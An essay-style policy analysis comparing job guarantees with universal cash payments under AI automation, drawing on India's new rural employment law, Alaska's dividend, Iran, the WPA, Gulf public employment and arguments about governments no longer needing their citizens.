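Under the new law, a state saves money when it refuses to provide work, even if it has not used up its allocation. Previously it lost money by refusing, provided that it paid the allowance. State politicians may still want the roads and the gratitude of the people who build them, but a state finance secretary who has to cut spending now has a reason to discourage applications, which clerks already know how to do.

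The government argues that fixed allocations make budgets predictable and leave the legal right to work intact. It also argues that states will manage the program better when they share the cost. A state that pays 40% of a false invoice does have more reason to check it. The central government can also give extra help after disasters. But the new law lacks the automatic expansion that the program had in 2020–21. Minsky wanted that feature most in a job guarantee, and workers would need it if automation eliminated many jobs at once.

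The funding would cover far fewer than the promised 125 days of work per household. The government's guide puts the annual requirement at 1.51 trillion rupees, including 957 billion from the central government. At 500 rupees a day, the total would pay for about 3 billion days of work. If these were divided equally among the roughly 58 million households that worked for MGNREGA in 2024–25, each would get 52 days, before deducting administrative costs. In July 2026 the minister said the central share was for the nine months to March 2027, which would bring the annual rate closer to 70 days. He also said the cost of providing all 125 days would depend on demand.

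The plan requires about 556 billion rupees from the states. Dhananjay Sinha of the brokerage Systematix expects them to spend 353 billion this fiscal year (Sangeetha G, 2026, *VB G RAM G*). That would be four times what they spent before, but less than two-thirds of the required amount.

Economists at the State Bank of India were more optimistic, estimating that the states together would gain about 170 billion rupees from a formula based on objective criteria, according to Lokmat Times' *VB G RAM G Act likely to make states net gainers*. The economists Jean Drèze and Rahul R. objected in The Wire that the bank had compared the new allocations with average spending over several past years, without adjusting for inflation. In their own comparison, which kept the total the same and changed only how the government divided it, seven of 16 large states gained and nine lost, with no clear shift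 from richer states to poorer ones. A state can also receive more from the central government and still be worse off after paying its 40% share of the cost. Bihar, Madhya Pradesh and Jharkhand, two of them run by the prime minister's party, formally objected to the new split, according to a freedom of information reply described in The News Minute.

A cap on federal money seems to damage cash programs much as it damages work programs. In 1996 the US Congress replaced open-ended federal funding for cash aid to poor families with a fixed grant to the states of about $16.5 billion a year. It has not raised the grant since, and inflation has cut its value by about half. After the 2008 financial crisis, the number of families receiving this aid rose only slightly, while food stamps, whose funding was not capped, reached more than 15 million additional people.

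### A pause at harvest

Each state must also stop public work for up to 60 days a year, covering the busiest weeks of sowing and harvest. The official guide notes that workers can still fit 125 days of work into the remaining 305. It also lists "prevention of wage inflation" among the law's benefits for farmers.

This statement is unusually frank about whom the pause helps. While the worksite is closed, the landowner in the earlier example can offer 50 again instead of 60. The laborers may get public work later, but they cannot use it to bargain over harvest pay.

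In July 2026, the new law's first month, the program provided 76.7 million person-days (one person-day is one day's work by one person), half the 153.3 million provided under MGNREGA in July 2025. The number of participating households fell by slightly more than half, to 6.9 million, according to The Wire (2026), which took these figures from press reports of the official dashboard. The ministry's count was higher, at about 90 million person-days, but that would still be a drop of 41%. July 2025 was already a poor month, since the July average over the previous four years was 215.6 million.

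The central government attributed the drop to sowing pauses, a recovering monsoon and problems with the changeover, according to Business Standard's *Rural jobs fall in VB-G RAM-G's first month, Centre cites sowing pause* (2026). The monsoon cannot explain much of the drop in the half of India's districts that were short of rain by early August, where people would have needed public work more than usual. The sowing pause is a better explanation, but it hardly excuses the government, which wrote it into the law. Jairam Ramesh of the opposition Congress party called the new program outright theft of employment.

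The ministry also said it had offered work to more than 98% of the households that asked, but that figure depends on which requests the clerks recorded. They may record very few in a village that has announced a pause, and they may not record a refusal when a woman's face check fails. Experts told Business Standard that one month was too early to judge the program, which was fair, since a change on this scale would have disrupted even a well-funded program.

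Work picked up afterward. In August, 12.4 million households requested work, 4.4% more than a year earlier, according to Business Standard's *Work demand under VB G RAM G stages smart recovery in August* (2026), although this figure counts requests rather than jobs provided. By September 24 the program had provided 316.9 million person-days, according to a government factsheet cited in Prokerala's *Workers listed under VB-G RAM G job scheme touch 10.88 crore* (2026). Daily person-days after July were between 40% and 75% higher than in July, depending on which July count is right, but still below the July 2025 level. The periods are not strictly comparable because farm work is seasonal.

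About 22.3 million households had shared that work, an average of 14 days each in 12 weeks. The factsheet gives an average wage of 283 rupees a day, although the lowest official rate is 300. The average may include work from before July, or workers may have lost pay because supervisors measured their output and found it too low.

Little national information is available on the harvest months. An official statement on October 24 only repeated the September totals, according to IANS's *10.88 crore active workers registered under 'VB-G RAM G' scheme* (2026). Telangana employed more than 500,000 people in a single day around the start of November, a state record under the new program, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Telangana Sets Single-Day Record Under VB-G RAM G* (2026). So some states can organize work quickly under the new rules. It should become clear in early 2027, toward the end of the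 fiscal year, whether they will keep paying for it once their allocations run out.

### The shrinking dividend in Alaska

Alaska has paid its dividend every year since 1982. A state formula once set the amount at about half of the Permanent Fund's average earnings over five years, shared equally among eligible residents. In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money, so each eligible resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state supreme court upheld the veto the next year, ruling that the dividend had to compete for money in the annual budget like any other spending.

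The legislature never repealed the formula, but it now sets the amount each year and has usually paid less than the formula provides. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 after promising full dividends, but legislators kept choosing smaller ones. The amount jumped to $3,284 in 2022, when oil prices were high, and then fell again. In 2026 the legislature set it at $1,000, plus $200 to help with energy costs, for nearly 600,000 people, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The first dividend was also $1,000, and prices have more than tripled since.

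Nobody could plan to quit a job on $1,200. White (2026), in *How to make the most of this year's $1,200 Permanent Fund check*, reports a financial adviser's suggestion to divide the check into equal thirds for spending, saving and splurging, or $400 each.

Alaska's Permanent Fund grew to $91.9 billion and sent the state $3.8 billion, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend as they choose, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). The 2026 payments to residents totaled about $720 million, a fifth of that transfer. Paying out the whole transfer would have given each recipient more than $6,000, but the state would have needed another source of money for schools, police and other services.

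Alaska has no state income tax, and legislators who want to avoid one can cut the dividend the state pays residents. A $1,000 cut to everyone's dividend costs someone who earns $20,000 a year 5% of their income, and someone who earns $200,000 0.5%. Well-paid residents may therefore prefer the cut to an income tax, even though they receive the dividend too. Universal payments give everyone a reason to oppose cuts, but people oppose them less if the alternative would cost them more.

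### Inflation and automatic increases

Iran's transfer lost its value without any such fight. When the government raised fuel and bread prices in December 2010, it began paying almost every resident 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The payments were roughly 29% of the median household's income. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei later found no evidence that the payments had led people to work less overall.

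Iran's government left its monthly cash payment unchanged for more than a decade. A fixed payment keeps 1/(1 + p)ⁿ of its purchasing power after n years of inflation at rate p. At 3% a year, roughly the US rate, 74% is left after ten years. At 25%, only 11% is left. Iran's inflation swung between about 10% and 40%, and by 2020 the payment had lost more than four-fifths of its value. The law survived and the payments continued, but they could no longer support anyone who wanted to refuse a job. In 2022 the government introduced larger payments that excluded the richest households.

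Automatic increases can keep inflation from eroding benefits. Since 1975 the US government has raised Social Security pensions in line with consumer prices without a new vote each time. Legislators can suspend such increases, as Britain did when it froze most working-age benefits for four years from 2016. But they then have to announce and defend the freeze, so the people who receive the benefits know who is responsible.

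India raised MGNREGA wages each year in line with a price index for farm laborers. This protected the daily wage but not the number of days of work, so a laborer could get a raise and still earn less over the year because the worksite was closed. A universal payment is easier to protect because everyone on the list gets the full amount, so a government that wants to save money has to cut or freeze the payment itself. A job guarantee needs protection for the wage, the number of days and the office that takes applications.

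### Programs that ended with the emergency

The WPA had no permanent law behind it. Congress funded it through relief acts passed year by year, so legislators could end it by not renewing them. By late 1942 war production had created jobs for nearly everyone who wanted one, and Roosevelt wrote that the agency had earned an "honorable discharge". It closed in mid-1943.

Minsky's job guarantee would also have shrunk to almost nothing during the Second World War, but it would have kept its offices, foremen and lists of useful projects ready for the next slump. The full employment bill of 1945 might have led to something similar, but its guarantee never became law. When American unemployment approached 8% in late 1949, the WPA no longer existed to hire people.

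Argentina's Jefes plan also began as an emergency measure, and it had nearly two million participants by 2003. As private jobs came back, the government moved people into training or cash programs and let the plan shrink. Monthly pay stayed at 150 pesos throughout, while prices rose. The plan had closed to new applicants in its first year, so the government could wind it down without repealing a right to work.

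A later change of government in Argentina gives the most direct comparison of how work programs and cash transfers fare when a government cuts spending. Javier Milei became president in December 2023 after promising drastic cuts. In January 2024 his government doubled the main cash allowance for children, but through that year it held pay in the country's main work program for poor people at 78,000 pesos a month while prices more than doubled.

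Milei wanted to cut out the organizations that gave out and supervised many of the public jobs. Some of these organizations led protests against him. The child allowance goes directly to parents, without such intermediaries. So the organizations that gave public workers some leverage over earlier governments also made the jobs program a target for his. But this does not show that a basic income would have been as safe as the child allowance, because the allowance is not universal and children attract more sympathy than unemployed adults do.

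Falling unemployment ended the WPA and helped to end Jefes. Automation could remove that threat, because the need for public jobs would not pass as it does after a slump, but the programs' ever-growing cost would then threaten them.

### What each policy would cost

Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 267 million adults in the United States would have a gross annual cost of $3.2 trillion, about three-fifths of federal revenue in 2025. A guaranteed job at $25 an hour, the minimum in Ayanna Pressley's resolution, pays $52,000 for a full-time year. The employer's payroll tax adds about $4,000. Another $14,000 for health insurance, supervision and materials would bring the annual cost per worker to $70,000.

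At that price, the two policies cost the same when about 46 million people, or 27% of a labor force of about 170 million, hold guaranteed jobs. If fewer people enroll, the job guarantee costs less than the cash transfers.

| Share of the labor force in guaranteed jobs | Number of jobs | Cost at $70,000 each | Cost at $80,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 6.8 million | $0.5 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
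| 10% | 17 million | $1.2 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| 27% | 46 million | $3.2 trillion | $3.7 trillion |
| 50% | 85 million | $6.0 trillion | $6.8 trillion |

The higher figure may be more realistic. Paul and colleagues estimated that 15 million jobs would cost $750 billion, or $50,000 a job, with average pay of $32,500. That is 54 cents of other costs for every dollar of wages. At the same ratio, a job paying $52,000 would cost $80,000, and the two policies would cost the same at 40 million jobs.

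Enrollment is much harder to predict than the cost of each job. The 4% in the table's top row matches the unemployment rate in November 2026, but people who already have jobs would apply too. Half of American jobs paid less than $23.80 an hour in May 2024, so a guaranteed $25 would attract a great many workers. If slightly under a quarter of the labor force switched to guaranteed jobs, the program would cost as much as the cash transfers, even before automation eliminated any jobs.

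Employers could keep most workers from leaving for guaranteed jobs by matching the public wage. Until they did, the guarantee that raises private wages the most could also be the most expensive. A lower public wage would limit that risk but give workers a weaker fallback.

For $3.2 trillion, the government could provide 46 million people with $52,000 each or 267 million people with $12,000 each. Paying every adult $52,000 would cost $13.9 trillion, more than two-fifths of annual GDP.

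A universal payment is less expensive than its gross cost suggests, because many people would pay theirs back in tax. With the $12,000 payment and 40% tax used in the comparison with a negative income tax, three people earning nothing, $20,000 and $70,000 would receive $36,000 in total and pay $36,000 in tax. The person with no earnings would end up $12,000 ahead, the one earning $20,000 would end up $4,000 ahead, and the one earning $70,000 would pay $16,000 more than she receives. The government would pay out $36,000, but only $16,000 would move from one person to the others.

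Widerquist estimated in 2017 that a payment of $12,000 per adult and $6,000 per child would have a gross cost of $3.4 trillion but a net cost of $539 billion. Paul and colleagues compared the gross cost of a basic income with the cost of their job guarantee, which greatly overstated the difference. Still, the government would have to collect the gross amount, or run a negative income tax with the delays described earlier. A politician who wants to cut the program will quote the gross cost and the tax rate.

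The net cost of a guaranteed job also differs from its $70,000 budget figure. About $12,000 would return to the federal government in income and payroll taxes, and some workers would stop claiming other benefits. The country also gets whatever the worker produces. If she spends the year visiting people who cannot cook, and the visits are worth $40,000 to them and their families, the net cost to society is far below the budget figure. If she builds Elster's unused road, the country gets nothing for her work and loses the materials. If she left a private job to take this one, society also loses what she would have produced there.

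The services provided under a job guarantee seldom bring in revenue. A widower who gets lunch through the program doesn't pay for it, so the government still has to fund the worker's wage. When tax revenue falls, officials can cut the program just as easily even if it is useful, and they may find it easier still if the people it serves are poor or old and live far apart.

Automation would also lower the value of the output. If a machine could do the same visits for $5,000 a year, and the widower liked the machine just as much, the worker's visits would save the country only $5,000. The government would then spend $70,000 to give her an income of $52,000, and the other $18,000 would mostly pay for insurance, supervision and the experience of having a job.

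### Paying for it when wages shrink

In 2024 individual income taxes provided about half of US federal revenue, and payroll taxes provided another third. Most of the money from these taxes comes from wages. As people lost private work, a job guarantee would cost more while the tax revenue that paid for it fell. Workers in the program would pay taxes too, but the government would recover only part of what it paid them.

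The net cost of a universal payment rises as people lose their earnings, even though its gross cost is fixed. If a machine takes over the $70,000 job in the three-person example, the government still pays out $36,000 but now collects $8,000 in tax. Both policies therefore need a tax on something other than wages.

A larger economy can make the programs affordable, but tax revenue may not keep up with production. Imagine a country that produces 100 a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners. It taxes wages at 30% and profits at 15%, which raises 24. Automation then increases production to 130 but cuts total wages to 39, leaving 91 for owners. At the same tax rates, revenue rises only to about 25. To collect 24% of production as before, the country would have to vote to raise the tax on profits from 15% to about 21%, and the owners paying it would by then be much richer.

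Korinek and Lockwood suggest taxing what people buy while people are the main consumers, and taxing AI systems after that. They compare the later tax to harvesting from a growing stock, such as a forest. If a government takes a lot now, people live better today but the AI economy grows more slowly, leaving less to tax later. The best rate depends on how much weight people give to the future. A voter with no wage and a small monthly payment might reasonably want the government to take more now.

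Other proposals would tax economic rent, which is the profit beyond the minimum that would have persuaded an owner to invest. Suppose investors would build a data center for a return of 8% a year, and it earns 20%. In principle, a government could tax the extra 12 percentage points without stopping anyone from building. A tax that also took part of the 8% would discourage some projects. But officials can't observe the return that investors would have accepted, and companies have an incentive to exaggerate it. Companies can also avoid the tax by reporting profits in other countries.

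In 2025, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi modeled how productive AI would have to be for its profits to fund a basic income worth 11% of US output, roughly the $12,000 payment. If governments took about 15% of those profits, AI would need to be at least five times as productive as existing automation at the tasks it can do. If they took a third, that requirement would fall by about half. The model assumes that no new jobs appear, which is a cautious assumption about wages, but the result depends heavily on how easily machines can replace people across the economy.

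A tax meant to slow automation would raise limited revenue. In the example from *The AI Layoff Trap*, a tax of 30 on each automated task reduces automation from 65% of tasks to 35%. If a worker's wage for a task is 100, the revenue could pay 30 to each displaced worker or 10.5 to everyone in the industry. The 30 might cover part of a public wage, but neither amount comes close to replacing the lost pay. A higher tax would not necessarily raise more, because firms would automate fewer tasks.

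Nayebi also found that a basic income is easier to fund when AI companies face little competition, because they make larger profits. With more competition, customers would get much of the benefit through lower prices, and a government would have to tax their spending to capture it. A payment that relied on AI profits would therefore be best funded when a few companies dominated the market, and those companies would also have the most money to lobby against taxes on those profits.

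## Whether either policy keeps institutions dependent on people

A government that raises most of its money from a few AI companies has good reason to care what those companies want, and may have less reason to care about everyone else. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argue that governments and companies treat ordinary people fairly well largely because they need them, and that AI could end that need. If so, either a job guarantee or a universal payment could support people for years without giving the government any reason to continue it, and studies of wages or well-being would not detect this weakness.

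### From need to neglect

Taken together, the two works make an argument in five steps.

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them for labor, taxes and military service.
2. AI will eventually supply most of this more cheaply than people can.
3. An institution that can do without people loses little by neglecting them.
4. Votes and consumer choices do not fully make up for this, because politicians and companies have respected them partly out of need.
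5. The losses compound. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

The conclusion is that governments would respond less and less to their citizens, even in countries that kept holding elections.

Kulveit and colleagues call voting, strikes and boycotts explicit influence, because people use them on purpose. People can have implicit influence without intending to. For example, a finance minister who wants more tax revenue has a reason to keep workers healthy and teach their children to read, even if nobody asks him to. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

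They also allow that people might live well for a time after losing this influence, perhaps on a basic income. They call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials until many people cannot afford necessities.

Drago and Laine use teaching as an example of a job that may not last even though most parents would rather leave their children with a person than a machine. Somebody has to pay for the school, and a government that no longer expects its schools to produce taxable workers has less reason to. Guaranteed care jobs have the same problem, since a family's wish for a human carer does not determine who will pay for one. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) applies this reasoning to cash transfers. He considers an extreme case in which economic output and military power no longer depend on a country's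 population, and expects that elites would then have no incentive to support a basic income.

Step 2 is a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stopped at partial automation, institutions would still need a great many people. Even if the forecast came true, step 3 could fail, because governments may have other reasons to serve people they don't need.

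### Need and power in the past

The best-known evidence that governments make concessions to people with power over them comes from the expansion of voting rights. In a 2000 paper, the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that the threat of revolution led nineteenth-century European elites to extend the vote to people who would then tax them. Elites facing riots could promise poor relief, but everyone knew they could withdraw it once the riots ended. The vote was harder to take back, so it made the promise believable. Free Systems' *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* draws on their work to argue that people extract social contracts from the powerful, and that AI companies therefore cannot design one in advance and hand it down.

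The power to revolt differs from being needed at work, though the two often went together in that period. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest that industry made it worthwhile to teach workers to read and bring them into cities, which also made it easier for them to strike for political representation. But fear of revolt does not explain every extension of the vote. The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued that many in the British elite wanted a wider franchise because it would shift spending from patronage to public goods such as sanitation. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without an imminent threat of revolution.

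Being needed gives people power only if they can withhold what others need from them, and sometimes it has made them less free. After the Black Death killed much of Europe's population, English landlords competed for scarce laborers and wages rose. But in much of eastern Europe, landlords who were short of labor later tied peasants to the land. American planters depended completely on enslaved workers, who had no political rights.

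Governments can also invest in people for reasons those people might not like. Kulveit and colleagues present mass schooling as a response to the state's dependence on its citizens, and cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan. Her research found that governments often expanded primary schooling after violent internal conflicts, to teach children to obey. Those governments did depend on their citizens, but mainly needed them not to rebel.

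### A stop-work test

Based on the dependence argument, one way to test any job or payment is to ask what the institution would lose if everyone taking part stopped tomorrow, and whether a machine could replace what it lost.

Let v be the daily value of a person's work to the institution, p her daily pay, and m the daily cost of a machine that could do the work. If she stops working, the institution saves her pay but either loses the value of her work or pays to run the machine, whichever costs less. It therefore loses the smaller of v and m, minus p. In the earlier wage example, that loss was 117 a day without a machine and 49 with one.

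The table applies the formula to public jobs that pay $200 a day, or $25 an hour. The other figures are invented.

| Role | Value of the work (v) | Cost of a machine (m) | Daily cost of a stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash recipient | No work to withhold | Not applicable | $0 |
| Make-work job | $0 | Not applicable | −$200 |
| Care work, no good machine | $300 | No machine available | $100 |
| Care work, good machine | $300 | $20 | −$180 |
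| Human reviewer the law requires | $5,000 | Law forbids one | $4,800 |
| The same reviewer after a repeal | $5,000 | $20 | −$180 |

A negative figure means that the government saves money when people stop. That was roughly the WPA strikers' position in 1939.

Cash transfers require no work in return, so recipients have no work to withhold. Those who also have jobs could strike there, but the payment itself doesn't make any institution depend on them. Taxes on what people receive from either program do little to make the government depend on them, since it is only collecting money it paid out.

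Care work passes the test as long as no machine can do it well. But the $300 of value goes to the people who receive the care, and a minister notices a stoppage only if they or their families protest. If he counts half of their loss, the stoppage saves the government $50 a day. Carers would have more leverage where families are organized, or where a lack of childcare keeps parents from jobs that employers need done.

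A strike could also speed up automation. Suppose a good machine exists but takes 90 days to install. The government loses $100 a day for each striking carer while it waits, or $9,000 in all. Once the machine is running, the government is $180 a day better off than before the strike, so it recovers the loss in 50 days. If it kept the carer anyway, it would be spending $180 a day to preserve her job and could stop at any time, so she would depend on the government much more than it depended on her.

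A legal requirement can make a person necessary even when a machine could do her work. Brookings lists "human in the loop" rules among the AI policies emerging in US states. If a person must review a decision before a company can refuse a loan, a walkout by reviewers stops the business. But the reviewers are necessary only while the law remains in force. Leicht expects such rules to meet strong opposition because they slow down companies and countries competing with others and resemble the bureaucratic hurdles that politicians already attack. A successful strike by reviewers would give opponents of the rules a new argument for repeal. A constitutional right, such as trial by a human jury, would be harder to remove.

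The formula doesn't suit soldiers or police officers, because a government fears losing their obedience. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this restrains rulers. A government cannot harm its soldiers' families too much, and individual soldiers and officials can refuse an order. The mayor of Minneapolis used this kind of power in 1939 when he refused to keep policing federal projects.

This protection depends on very few people. The United States has about 1.3 million active-duty troops, equal to less than 1% of its labor force. Troops protect the public only if they sympathize with it, and rulers can look for enforcers who don't. Bahrain's monarchy recruited foreigners into its police, and in 2011 it put down mass protests with the help of Saudi troops. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could further reduce the number of people whose cooperation rulers need. Neither a job guarantee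 nor a cash transfer would change that, although recipients of either would need officials to refuse to help a government ignore an election.

A guaranteed job therefore makes the worker economically necessary only where somebody with influence over the budget wants the output and a machine would be a poor or slow replacement. Many jobs in care, repair and transport could meet both conditions under partial automation. Under full automation very few would, and a country that kept people in the others would bear a cost its rivals could avoid. Kulveit and colleagues expect such competition to wear down governments that try.

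### Customers without wages

Supporters of cash transfers sometimes reply that companies will always need customers. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, describes a paradox in which firms produce more while falling wages leave fewer people able to buy, and he recommends a basic income partly to keep up demand. Consumer spending is around 70% of the US economy, so it seems odd to think that business could do without it.

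A single company wants a recipient's money. If goods that sell for $100 cost $60 to make, the company earns $40 when she buys them, so it will compete for her business, and she can punish it by shopping elsewhere. Both policies preserve this kind of influence. A guaranteed job paying $52,000 a year gives each person more of it than a $12,000 payment, though fewer people would have the job.

Companies as a group are in a different position if their own taxes fund the payment. They pay $100 in tax, a recipient spends the $100 with them, and they use up $60 worth of energy, materials and machine time to make what she buys. Together they would be $60 better off without the tax or the customer. So a company might advertise to recipients and also lobby to end their payments.

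A mass refusal to buy would not solve this. Recipients need food and heating, so they could not sustain it for long, and the owners would still have the machines. Drago and Laine point out that states want territory and that rich individuals may want to settle Mars, so an economy could remain active through projects that involve no ordinary consumers. Consumers have much more bargaining power under partial automation, when most demand still comes from wages that companies pay for work they need.

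Companies also depend on the public for savings. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models an economy in which workers' savings help pay for automation. It defines breakaway as the point at which savings from capital and AI income are enough to pay for further automation.

An invented example illustrates their idea. A country earns 100 a year, of which workers get 60 and save 5%, while owners get 40 and save 30%. Workers therefore save 3 and owners save 12, so an investment of 14 in further automation requires some of the workers' money. Later, wages have fallen to 30 and owners' income has risen to 70. Owners now save 21, so they can pay for the required investment alone even if it has grown to 18. They could still do so if the change had reduced the country's income to 95, with 65 going to owners, because they would save 19.5.

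Edhan and Hellman show that this can happen in general. More automation can bring breakaway closer even when it lowers total output, because it shifts income toward owners. They also find that investors may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, because they expect the savings to run out. The model contains no data on any actual economy, but it suggests that being savers would protect people for only part of the transition. A recipient who saved some of her basic income would also be lending the owners money raised by taxing those same owners.

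### What oil states suggest

Several governments have lived mainly on oil income, and political scientists call them rentier states. Gray's *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States* summarizes their theory that oil income frees a state from its society and lets it buy off demands for democracy. No country runs on machines alone, so if AI profits work like oil, the record of these states is the closest thing to a test of the dependence argument.

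Researchers disagree about that record. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that becoming more reliant on oil did not generally make a country more authoritarian. They suggested that weak states may come to rely on oil because they lack other industries. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that oil did hinder democracy from around 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies had kept most of the profits, so governments did not have that money to use.

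If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes from money that reaches the government without passing through its citizens. A tax on AI companies large enough to pay for either policy would bring in that kind of money. Drago and Laine suggest watching public accounts for such revenue. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

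Oil states have also treated their people very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had oil and gas income of a little over $8,000 per person a year, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor.

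Neither ruler needed his people's labor to raise money, so something else must explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog point to the threat of revolt, and Oman's sultan had come to power during a rebellion. Drago and Laine accept this but expect the protection to fail under AI. A ruler who grants benefits out of fear can return to repression when the fear passes, and surveillance and cheap armed drones might make revolt hopeless. The example still counts against a strict version of step 3, because for some forty years Oman's government served people it did not need as workers.

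### Public jobs in the Gulf

The six Gulf monarchies have come closer than most governments to guaranteeing their citizens a job. For decades, citizens who wanted a government job could usually expect one, though they had no enforceable legal claim to it. Hertog (2020), in *The case for an Arabian Universal Basic Income*, calls this an implicit guarantee and says about two-thirds of employed citizens have public jobs. According to the Economic Research Forum, foreigners make up close to 70% of the Gulf workforce and mostly work for private companies. Gulf citizens live somewhat like people with guaranteed jobs in an automated economy, except that migrants do the work instead of machines.

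GLMM's *Percentage distribution of employed national and non-national populations, by sector of employment* collects official figures from 2017 and 2018 that show a sharply divided labor market.

| Country | Employed citizens who work for the government | Employed foreigners who do |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 84.2% | 5.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 83.2% | 7.2% |
| Qatar | 81.1% | 6.3% |
| Oman | 45.0% | 2.0% |
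| Saudi Arabia | 44.7% | 0.8% |
| Bahrain | 34.0% | 1.6% |

Other counts are higher. An article from Boston University gives about 66% for Saudis and 90% for Emiratis. The sources may differ in how they count soldiers and employees of state-owned companies.

Citizens have gained a great deal materially. Hertog lists free education and health care, cheap energy and a large middle class. Saudi men in public jobs earn about twice what they would in private ones, according to Boston University, and Hertog puts the gap for Kuwaitis at around $1,400 a month. He also describes much of this employment as unproductive, so by the stop-work test many of these jobs are closer to make-work than to care work.

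They have not brought much political power. Citizens are a privileged class but often lack political rights, as Al-Bab's *The Gulf's employment crisis (6)* (2014) describes. When uprisings spread across the Arab world in 2011, Gulf rulers mostly offered money. Saudi Arabia's response came to $129 billion, and Oman raised its minimum wage from $364 to $520 a month, according to bpb's *Arab Spring and Labor Markets*. Al-Atiqi argues in *Laboring Against Themselves* (2013) that these measures only deepened people's dependence on the state.

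Kuwait's government gave every citizen 1,000 dinars (about $3,600) and free food rations, but protesters kept demanding political reform, according to Chatham House's *Kuwait's Black Monday* (2011). The prime minister resigned in November 2011. Evidently, people who live on state money can still turn against the state. But widespread government employment did not prevent Kuwait's emir from dissolving the elected parliament in May 2024 and suspending parts of the constitution for up to four years. A few years earlier, more than four-fifths of employed Kuwaitis had worked for the government.

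Public employment did not by itself cause the Gulf's lack of democracy, since ruling families held power before the oil money arrived. Kuwait and Qatar also employ nearly the same share of their citizens, but for most of the past sixty years only Kuwait had a parliament that could seriously challenge ministers. The Gulf evidence is better suited to the narrower question of whether a public job gives its holder power over the government that provides it.

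Kuwait's strikes suggest that how much a government depends on its workers varies with the job. In 2011 state oil workers negotiated raises of up to 66%, according to ITUC's *Strikes occur despite restrictions* (2012). Customs officers, port workers and ministry staff then walked out for better pay, and the government banned strikes. In April 2016 oil workers struck for three days over a plan to cut public pay, and the country's oil output at first fell by more than half. Stratfor, a firm that analyzes geopolitics, reported that the government partly exempted them from the plan after several weeks of talks. Social security staff also won a raise after a strike in 2014, but they had to stay out for more than a month, according to AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf.

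These workers won money from a government that had plenty of it, and their leverage was limited. According to RANE's *Kuwait Stumbles Amid Critical Reform* (2016), Kuwait found it hard to cut public pay because few foreigners held these jobs, so it threatened to hire more foreigners. The same limit would apply to people whom machines could replace.

The foreigners who do most of the Gulf's private-sector work are in the opposite position, since these economies would stop without them. Yet they have even less power than citizens, because their right to stay usually depends on an employer who can recruit someone else if they complain. The stop-work test therefore has to cover replacement by other people as well as by machines, and whether people can stop work together without losing their homes or their right to remain in the country.

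The guarantee is shrinking even for citizens. Hertog (2023), in *The end of the old social contract in the Gulf*, reports that young people in Bahrain, Oman and Saudi Arabia have lost the access to government jobs that their parents had. They now compete with low-paid migrants for private work. Hertog (2025), in *When rentier patronage breaks down*, sees these excluded citizens as a new social class that helps explain political unrest in the region since the late 2000s. Some organizations that represent them have begun to show solidarity with migrant workers, whose low pay holds down wages for everyone in private jobs. This solidarity may be a more promising source of power than government posts were, because private employers need the work.

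Hertog would replace much of the guarantee with cash. Under his 2020 plan, Kuwait would use money from energy subsidies to pay each adult citizen outside the public sector $700 a month, and each child $230. Citizens could then afford to take lower-paid private jobs. He presents this as a way to repair budgets and labor markets. It would also move people from unnecessary office jobs into work that somebody wants done. Cash transfers in the Gulf might therefore make employers depend on citizens more than public jobs do, but only while private employers still need people.

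### Norway's head start

Norway has oil wealth too, and it is among the world's most democratic countries. Its public fund was worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 a person, when Drago and Laine wrote *The Intelligence Curse*. Unlike Alaska's fund, it pays for public services instead of sending out checks. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, stresses that the country had been a stable democracy since 1905, long before it found oil, and already had honest officials, working courts and a press that watched them.

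One country is weak evidence, but Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti that found a similar pattern in other countries. Most became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for rich democracies that might soon depend on AI profits.

Norway has never faced the full problem, though. If oil provides 30% of the government's revenue, much of the other 70% comes from people's work and spending. Norwegian employers also need staff, and the army drafts young men and women. Norway's history shows that good institutions can manage a large flow of money that citizens did not earn when the country still needs those citizens for nearly everything else.

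### Pensioners and the people who pay for them

Pensions are hard to explain if governments support only the people they need. Trammell and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, point out that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to destitute, disabled and above all elderly people, whose labor few consider valuable. They see no law of nature that would stop these transfers from continuing indefinitely.

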